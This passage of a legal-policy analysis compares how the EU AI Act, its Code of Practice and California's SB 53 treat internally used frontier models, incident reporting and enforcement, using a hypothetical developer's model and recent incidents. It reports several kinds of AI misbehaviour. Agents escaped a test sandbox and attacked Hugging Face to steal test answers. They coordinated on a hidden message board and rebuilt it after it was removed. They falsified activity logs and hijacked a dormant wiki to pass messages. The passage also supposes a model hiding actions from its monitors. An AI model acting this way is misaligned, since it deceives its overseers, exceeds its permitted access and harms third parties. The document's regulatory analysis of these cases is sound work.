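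Pistillo reads the AI Act's research exclusions as making little difference. Article 2(8) stops applying once a company puts a system into service, including for its own staff. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the *sole* purpose, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. Using a model to design a better commercial model would be product research, so Article 2(6) would not apply.

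The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on developing a product. By analogy, a model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception would fall under the scientific exclusion. The analogy is imperfect because some pure science is enormous; Pistillo's example is the Large Hadron Collider.

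Two other phrases in the EU AI Act suggest that duties can begin before release, because they would be almost pointless otherwise. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model as well as from its marketing and use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that the compute condition "will be met", which can be before training starts.

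### The argument that internal models are exempt

Pistillo also sets out the case for exempting models used only inside the company, without adopting it. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that put *systems* into service or place general-purpose *models* on the market, and the legislators could easily have added models put into service if they had wanted to cover them. Article 3(63) also supports exemption, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for development until they reach the market.

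Someone who favours exempting internal models can accept the wording of Articles 52 and 55, because a model intended for sale needs safety work before it goes on sale, and its developer can know in advance that it will pass the threshold. Pistillo notes that whether the Act imposes these early duties on the models it covers is a separate question from whether it covers a model that stays inside the company.

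Relying on recital 97 weakens the argument for coverage. EU courts can use a recital to interpret a law but do not let it override the law's articles. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a broad reading of recital 109, which seems to exempt more research than Article 2(6) does. A company could use the same principle to argue that recital 97 cannot add internal models to an article that leaves them out.

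Even if recital 97 has full force, a company could rely on its exemption for internal processes, though that would depend heavily on the word "essential". A company can sell its products without a model that only summarises meetings for the finance team, but the exemption is much harder to claim for a model that writes most of the code for those products. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A company in that position could still argue that no particular model is essential because an older one could do the same work more slowly.

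Delaney and colleagues are more cautious than Pistillo, writing that the EU rules "arguably" address internal use. The argument for coverage seems stronger for a model that does much of a company's commercial development than for one that does only office work. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked for guidance on how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply in practice. The Commission may have to take a position anyway, since its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents during testing.

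### How the arguments apply to model C

Model C is well above the EU's threshold, and only Larch's staff use it. Whether the EU duties apply depends on what they use it for, where they work and whether Larch plans to sell it.

| What Larch does with C | For coverage | For exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares it for release in the EU | Notification is due once Larch knows C will pass the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from development | Article 3(63) leaves out models still in development |
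| Lets engineers in Dublin use it to build Larch's products | C is part of a system in service in the EU, so it counts as placed on the market | This is an internal process, and Larch could build the products without C |
| Lets only staff in California use it | Larch may share C's output with staff in the EU | Larch has not put C into service in the EU |
| Uses it only in experiments on deception | Larch did not develop C solely for science | Testing before a model goes into service falls under Article 2(8) |

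Larch has the weakest case for exemption if it is preparing C for release, because the Commission already expects notifications before or during training. It has a much better case if only staff in California use C. Article 2(1)(c) covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, and Pistillo suggests this could include research results sent to European colleagues. But that provision refers to systems, not models, and Larch could keep the results in California.

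The case would be harder if C generated training data in California for a model that Larch later sold in Europe. The Act would cover the new model, but it is unclear whether anyone in the EU would be using C's "output".

Even if the Act covers C, the AI Office may learn little about it. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires a Model Report when a signatory places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, they expect the Office to receive mainly the company's general framework. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their argument that recital 97 treats most internal models as placed on the market. If that argument also applies to the Code, Larch would have to submit a full Model Report on C.

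### Internal use under California law

SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but only by large frontier developers. Their frameworks must cover how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and the review they conduct before using a model "extensively" within the company.

The statute does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on its work. Suppose 20 researchers at Larch use C to run thousands of experiments a day. Their use is extensive if measured by the amount of work but limited if measured by the number of users. Larch can choose the measure in its framework and has some reason to choose one that postpones the review.

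Larch does not have to publish a transparency report on C. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), giving a model to a third party does not count as deploying it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Larch can therefore give C to an outside laboratory for testing without having to publish a report. The exception is sensible, because a developer that had to publish a report before getting outside help might not ask for any.

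Under the duty specific to internal use, developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives Cal OES in writing. The statute sets no maximum interval, so if Larch chose to report once a year, the dispute would be over whether that was reasonable. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers can file.

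Quarterly summaries can miss a lot. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and that whole period could have fallen between two filings. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then trains further every day in February. By March the system may have very different abilities, and SB 53 does not specify which changes require an update before the next summary.

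### If a company makes no assessment

The phrase "any assessment" leaves open whether a company that makes no assessment must file a summary. Read literally, such a company does not have to, because it has nothing to summarise. The provision does not require companies to carry out assessments or to report that they made none.

The Attorney General could reasonably counter that the Legislature set a regular schedule for these summaries, which makes little sense if a company can avoid them all by never looking for risks. More importantly, a company must describe in its framework how it approaches "assessing and managing" the risk from internal use, and must then comply with that framework. Whether it has to make an assessment therefore depends mostly on how it words the framework.

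Suppose Larch is choosing between three versions of this part of its framework:

- **"We assess every model before staff use it, and every three months afterwards."** Larch must assess C on that schedule and send summaries of the results. If it skips an assessment, it breaches its framework.
- **"We assess internal use when we judge that the risk has materially changed."** Larch can probably go several quarters without an assessment, provided it can defend its judgement that the risk has stayed about the same.
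- **"We manage internal use by restricting access."** Larch has described how it manages the risk but not how it assesses it, so the framework is arguably incomplete.

The second version is probably close to the vaguest wording that would still satisfy the statute. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum for them, it has a reason to make fewer or less thorough assessments.

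The Office of Emergency Services would also find it hard to know why a developer had filed nothing. The developer may have made no assessment, chosen a long schedule, broken the law, or never trained a frontier model. California has no register of covered developers to help the Office tell these cases apart. Kwon and Casper explain that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register, but not to list the models they use internally.

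When a company files, the Office receives a summary without the underlying test data. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements, so it should apply to the summary. But the statute gives the Office no procedure for checking a summary against the tests behind it.

### Who can read the summaries

The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and protect them from unauthorised access. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or researcher cannot obtain them through a public records request.

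There are good reasons for this secrecy. A summary might describe how a company monitors employees who can copy model weights, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such details could help a malicious insider. Confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to admit problems.

The restrictions may also keep the summaries from officials who could use them. SB 53 expressly allows the Attorney General and the Office to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not give the same permission for internal-use summaries. The Office's annual report to the Legislature, which combines and anonymises information from several companies, covers only incidents.

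Suppose Larch reports that C has started to hide actions from its monitors but has not caused an incident that Larch must report by law. A national security agency might urgently want this information. The Office could argue that someone at the agency has a "need to know", but the statute does not clearly apply that phrase to anyone outside the Office's staff. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

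The public can read the framework, apart from redactions, to learn how a company plans to assess internal use, but cannot learn from the summaries what the company found.

### AI that speeds up the developer's own research

Companies use their models to write code, run experiments and design training for the next model. The more this speeds up research, the less time the company and regulators have to test each new model and fix its problems. Testing one model before its release would not measure this risk, because the risk comes from the whole research operation, which may use several models, most of the company's computing power and hundreds of staff.

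METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public attempt so far to measure such acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. The estimate is uncertain because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

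If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, a quarterly summary now covers twice as much change as before, so fixed reporting schedules are somewhat less useful.

Neither law expressly requires a developer to measure this acceleration. SB 53's most relevant clause is about managing catastrophic risk from internal use. Faster research is not a catastrophic risk in itself, because the law's definition requires a single disastrous incident. But the definition covers a developer's use of a frontier model that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", and the two models need not be the same. If Larch used C to build a successor so quickly that it missed signs that the successor could escape control, its use of C could arguably have contributed to a resulting disaster. Larch would then have had to manage that risk under its framework. It would reply that the chain of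 events was too long to count as "foreseeable and material".

In the EU, the relevant words are "development" and "use" in Article 55. Pistillo notes that recital 110 also mentions the risk of models training other models. The Code is more direct and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk that signatories must consider.

The AI Office can also learn about an internal model through the Code, even if the dispute over recital 97 remains unsettled. In a Model Report, a signatory must describe how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. If Larch planned to use C to improve model A, its report on A would have to mention this, even if C were exempt. But the Code requires only a high-level description, which could leave out how much C speeds up the work.

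Anthropic has started to publish some of this information voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. These measures describe the company, so they would fit better in a firm-level report than in a report on one model. Larch could leave all such measures out of its California summary if it had not used them to assess catastrophic risk.

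### Many agents or models acting together

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and have other models assign and review their work. Kwon and Casper warn that such a group can behave in ways that none of its members would alone. Testing each model separately may therefore miss the danger.

Suppose Larch has copies of model C write code and copies of model B check it. In separate tests, C inserts a serious security flaw in one task out of 10,000, and B misses one flaw in 20. Over a million tasks, C would insert about 100 flaws. If B's mistakes are unrelated to C's, about five would get through. But if Larch trained both models on similar data, B may overlook the kinds of flaw that C tends to make, and nearly all 100 could get through. Larch would have to test the two models together to find out how many B would miss.

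In California, Larch's framework has to cover C but not B, which is below the compute threshold. Larch could therefore assess C carefully and leave out B, the model that is supposed to catch C's mistakes. The Attorney General's best argument against this is that Larch has a duty to manage the risk that a frontier model gets around oversight, and B is part of the oversight of C.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can cover a group of agents, because an incident "involving a frontier model" may also involve other software. But the definition excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. Larch could try to use this exclusion by blaming B for missing the flaw, but that defence would probably fail because C wrote the flaw.

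The requirement of a "single incident" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 2,000 agents running on C each steal $600,000 from a different company over several weeks, for a total of $1.2 billion. That passes the statute's $1 billion threshold if the thefts count as one coordinated attack, but not if each counts separately. The statute does not explain how to count them, and it may be hard to tell whether the agents coordinated or just behaved alike because they shared a model.

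The EU AI Act has no such threshold. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks and their sources, and a model's interaction with other models could be one of those sources. But a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Larch could argue that the danger in its coding operation comes from how it arranged the models, not from either model's capabilities. The AI Office could answer that the arrangement is dangerous only because the models are so capable.

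The Code gives the AI Office a more practical way to raise the issue. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must re-evaluate a model when certain factors change, including the computing power it uses in operation and the tools it can access. Such a change may also require an updated Model Report. Going from ten copies of A to 10,000, or letting A give orders to other models, could well require both. The company would still be the first to judge whether the change mattered.

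Both laws leave a larger gap when the models belong to different companies, because neither makes anyone responsible for assessing those models together. Article 55 requires each provider to assess the risks from its own model, and a California framework covers only the developer's own frontier models. Suppose agents running on Larch's model A negotiate prices with agents running on Sorrel's model D, and together they behave in a way neither company saw in testing. Each company could test its own model against the other's released model, but neither would see the other's private instructions or monitoring records.

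## Reporting incidents

Both laws also require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A California official said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

### What California requires

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, recognises four kinds:

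1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

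The first three count only if the harm has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Larch's model A, Larch would have to tell the state only if the theft led to a death or injury. The same condition would apply if model C escaped and spent a month on the open internet. Larch would not have to report an incident involving model B, even if it caused a death, because model B is below the compute threshold and the statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

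The injury condition was a late addition. In a 2025 press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to later amendments. Before those amendments, developers would apparently have had to report loss of control even if it injured no one.

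A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour deadline is of limited use because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose C escapes and starts interfering with a hospital's computers but has not yet harmed any patients. Unless C also deceived Larch in the way the fourth category describes, SB 53 does not require a warning. Larch would presumably warn the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it to.

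The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, so a company attacked by another company's model could file its own report. The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can also designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, and a developer may then follow those instead.

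### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission (2025), in draft guidance, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction or other incident "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several outcomes:

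- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

That guidance explains the definition only for high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves out general-purpose models. For those, the detail comes from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which sets four deadlines for signatories:

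| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

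The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also covers cases where the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so the company doesn't need proof. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

The first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company records anything it doesn't yet know and updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It then has another 60 days to submit a final version with a root cause analysis. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the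 Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025.

Signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. California's statute doesn't list such steps, though large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

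Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a company that reports a breach does not automatically face sanctions.

It is unclear whether a signatory to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach that caused no other serious harm. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but they are not on the Act's list of outcomes, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority.

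### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability in an environment with no internet access. They escaped this environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers, although no human had instructed them to do so.

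The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own testing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

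OpenAI told the investigators that it had already detected irregular activity in May. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI found and removed the agents' message board before the attack, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

The known harm was limited. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agents reached OpenAI customers' data or had broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

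### The four California categories

The **model weights** category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, only if it results in injury. The agents were looking for test answers and nobody was injured, so the category does not apply.

The agents' conduct resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But the harm was far below the definition's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

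**Loss of control** is a good everyday description of what happened. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's representative would not say whether the term applied, explaining that it has both technical and legal meanings and that the company was still investigating. Whether it applies doesn't affect the duty to report, because this category also requires death or bodily injury.

Deception is the only category that could apply. In a July commentary, Arnold and Llerena found each of its elements uncertain.

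One requirement was that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents may just have been using every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions.

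Under SB 53, the deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This element is probably met, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the test was not designed to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED overstates the exclusion when it writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

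Finally, the deception had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential consequences of agents' actions, and an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties.

A decent argument on the other side is that the test in SB 53 is whether the incident demonstrates increased risk, not whether it came close to killing anyone. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction is fairly direct evidence that a model can do what the definition of catastrophic risk describes. The statute also gives no baseline for "increased". The test is much easier to meet if the comparison is with what the developer believed before the incident than if it is with other advanced models.

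The evidence of deception became stronger after Arnold and Llerena wrote. According to Mission Local, METR's report in late August found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying the records a developer uses for monitoring is close to the clearest example of the fourth category. It also affects the risk, because a developer that can't trust its logs is less able to stop the next incident. Küsters, however, writes that concealment was not the main problem. Some agents appear to have recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI had no practical way to spot this among millions of records.

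### The state's answer

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI and other companies from voluntary disclosures, not from a reporting obligation (*Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, transcribed by CalMatters). When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether anyone had filed a report through the state's portal, Snow replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

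He did not explain which part of the definition the event did not meet. Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them, including those for injuries and property damage. Neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. The Office may have considered the fourth category privately. If so, it reached its view before METR published its findings about the logs.

Snow's conclusion was defensible given what was public at the time, because the question of catastrophic risk was open and a developer could reasonably have answered no. The conclusion is harder to defend as final now that there is evidence of false logs. SB 53 does not require the Office to reopen the question when new facts emerge, and a developer that filed nothing has no report to amend.

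A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible as a general principle. A witness from Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told the same hearing that the company blocks almost 31 billion "cyber events" a day, and no agency could usefully read reports on even a tiny fraction of them.

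But the defence doesn't really address this incident, in which a company's own models attacked somebody else. Most cybersecurity incidents involving AI companies are attacks on them by people. Snow himself told legislators at the hearing that these incidents differed from the usual cyber threats because "there was no attacker". A rule that covered only attacks by a company's own models would produce few reports.

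The Office has since briefed developers on their obligations and said it is still evaluating the thresholds. California later sued OpenAI over the intrusion, but under other laws. The Office's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, covers only critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed, so it does not have to include the incident that prompted the hearing.

### Whether the EU required a report

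As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI would have had to send the AI Office a first report within five days if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI realised on 21 July, the day it told the public, that its models were involved, the deadline was 26 July, but it probably knew somewhat earlier. Whether it owed a report depends on two assumptions.

The first is that the EU's duties covered at least one of the models. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside those duties, because the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

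But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If that release included the EU, the exclusion for testing before a model goes on the market would not obviously cover GPT-5.6 Sol. The unreleased model might not be exempt either, because if it came from the same pretraining run as GPT-5.6 Sol, the Commission's rule on versions would arguably make it part of a model already on the market. Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also supports coverage because it refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use."

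The second assumption is that the intrusion was a serious incident. It looks like one under the Code's list of deadlines, which names cyberattacks as an example. But under the Act's definition it must have led to one of the listed harms, and Hugging Face is not an obvious example of critical infrastructure. The best argument is probably about fundamental rights, since the intrusion may have led to an infringement of data protection law if the agents obtained anyone's personal data. OpenAI's statement that they had no "broad" access to customer data does not rule that out. Hugging Face's losses might also amount to serious harm to property, but no estimate of them is public.

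If both assumptions hold, OpenAI owed the EU a report, even though the Commission could not yet impose fines in July. The case for a report under EU rules is still far from certain, but it is stronger than in California, where the incident had to be reported only if it involved both deception and catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's handling of another incident suggests that it reads the EU duty fairly broadly, or at least prefers not to test its limits. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this, but would not say when it received it.

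Nothing was stolen from the wiki, and nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm, so the case for calling the takeover a serious incident is weaker than for Hugging Face. OpenAI has not explained which obligation it was meeting, so the filing doesn't establish that the law required a report. It does show that a company can report an incident before classifying it.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

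Wiener told Mission Local in September that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident because the bill included several ways for an incident to become reportable. In July he had defended SB 53 to KQED as "meaningful and impactful" but said the work was not finished.

The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a model the bill covered. The final version defined this as an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

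- the model acts autonomously other than at a user's request
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escape or are released by accident
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm

The Hugging Face incident fits the third route well, since the test environment was a technical control that failed. It probably fits the first too, because OpenAI asked its agents to solve hacking problems but not to attack a real company. Neither route requires injury or deception, so Wiener is right that SB 1047 removed two of the main obstacles in SB 53.

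The remaining obstacle is the requirement of an increased risk of critical harm, which SB 1047 defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of conduct, or comparably grave harm. This requirement is close to the element of SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy. OpenAI could have argued, as it could under SB 53, that an attack with limited damage did not demonstrate an increased risk. At least one of the models would also have had to meet SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds, and it is plausible but unconfirmed that one did.

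SB 1047 also had a stricter deadline. A developer would have had to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. A cautious company would probably have reported the attack on Hugging Face under that rule. Wiener's claim is therefore likely correct, but the bill's text doesn't make it certain.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

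After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Its representative told the August hearing that Claude had not broken out of a closed environment. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and the organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets in the test. Meta has also disclosed that its AI gained unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems.

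The Anthropic cases fit SB 53's definition even less well than the OpenAI case. Nobody was hurt, and a model that uses a connection someone left open has not obviously deceived its developer. Anthropic's representative also told legislators that one of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report about that model no matter what it had done.

Anthropic found these cases only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so even if the law had covered these cases, the deadline would not have started running while the evidence sat unread in Anthropic's logs.

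### When a report depends on what it is meant to reveal

Arnold and Llerena see a more general problem in these cases. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, without a thorough investigation. SB 53 makes reporting depend on the answers, although reports are meant to help the state find them.

Suppose agents running on Larch's model C break into a supplier's systems. Larch learns of the break-in and C's involvement on 1 March. On 20 March its engineers discover that the agents altered their logs, and on 10 April outside experts conclude that the deception demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. Assume that each set of rules applies to C and the breach is serious.

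| Rule | When the clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 1 March, when Larch learns that C was involved | 6 March |
| SB 1047 | When Larch has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, perhaps 1 March | 4 March |
| SB 53, as the state might read it | 20 March, when Larch discovers the deception | 4 April |
| SB 53, as Larch might read it | 10 April, when Larch learns that all the elements are met | 25 April |

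Larch could also decide on 2 March to fix the security hole without examining the logs. It would then never discover the deception and might never have to file a report under SB 53. Its framework might rule this out if Larch has promised in it to investigate such events fully. Otherwise, the statute gives a developer that suspects something serious a reason not to investigate.

Investigating an incident can depend heavily on the company's cooperation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour, but it could have refused. Their inquiry produced the evidence about the faked logs, which matters a great deal to SB 53's fourth category. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the review to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards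 had worked or how effectively it had responded.

Even if OpenAI had filed a report in California, the four required facts would have left out most of what Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The EU Code's final report would cover some of this, because it must explain the root cause and any safeguard failures.

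The Code also handles uncertainty better, since a company can file what it knows and add the rest later. But its reporting duty still depends on harm, so it is weak on near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory has to report data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that did happen. If OpenAI had found its agents' message board in May and shut it down permanently, there would probably have been no serious incident and therefore no report, although the AI Office would have had good reason to want a report.

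Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and that California will need to ensure developers report enough about serious incidents. A narrow definition of such incidents works against that purpose, because the most informative ones are often those in which nobody has been hurt yet. A broader definition would produce more false alarms, but a four-question form takes little time to fill in.

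## Checking compliance and imposing penalties

A developer that breaks either law holds most of the evidence of the violation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand that evidence, test the model and order changes. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General sue for a civil penalty, but gives the state no new power to inspect a company.

### How the Commission can investigate

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, or for any other information needed to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

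If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

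An evaluation of this kind is better for checking model-level duties than firm-level ones. Testers with access to Larch's model A could find out whether it helps with making a biological weapon, but not whether Larch's chief risk officer also runs its product team or whether the board ever saw the test results. To learn those things, the Commission would have to request documents and rely on the replies, or hear from someone inside the company. Neither article mentions searching a company's offices, which the Commission can do in competition cases.

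The law firm briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) reports that the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that it has formal powers. These dialogues are sensible while the rules are new, because a company can fix a problem without first arguing about whether it broke the law. But the public learns little from them, and the Office may give up some leverage, since the fine for misleading answers probably applies only when the Office has made a formal request.

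Other companies can also alert the Office. A bank that builds a chatbot on model A could complain that Larch has withheld documentation the bank needs. But the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* requires complainants to identify themselves, which a bank that depends on Larch may not want to do. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes a separate tool through which any person or company can complain about AI systems, also under their own name.

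### How California would learn of a breach

SB 53 has no equivalent of Articles 91 and 92. It doesn't require an independent audit or give any official the right to inspect a developer or test its models. The Attorney General can compare what a company has published with what it appears to have done, as the Midas Project did in its complaints about OpenAI. Incident reports may reveal more, but the developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported.

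The Attorney General can still subpoena a company under his general powers, as Rob Bonta did with OpenAI. In the lawsuit that followed, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the subpoenas did not get the state the internal records it would need to judge compliance. Under the EU AI Act, an incomplete answer to a formal request is itself grounds for a fine.

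The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, has two further limits. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a developer with a secret defence contract might have a reason to withhold information. It also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, can't add its own inspections.

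### Whistleblowers in California

An employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a company skipped a test. SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not use a contract to stop them from disclosing a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate if they do. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

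SB 53's whistleblower protections clearly cover the tester at Larch who measures whether model C can help with a biological weapon. They probably don't cover an engineer who trains C and sees a manager delete the results, because assessing that risk is not the engineer's job. They don't cover a specialist at an outside laboratory either, since the definition includes only employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

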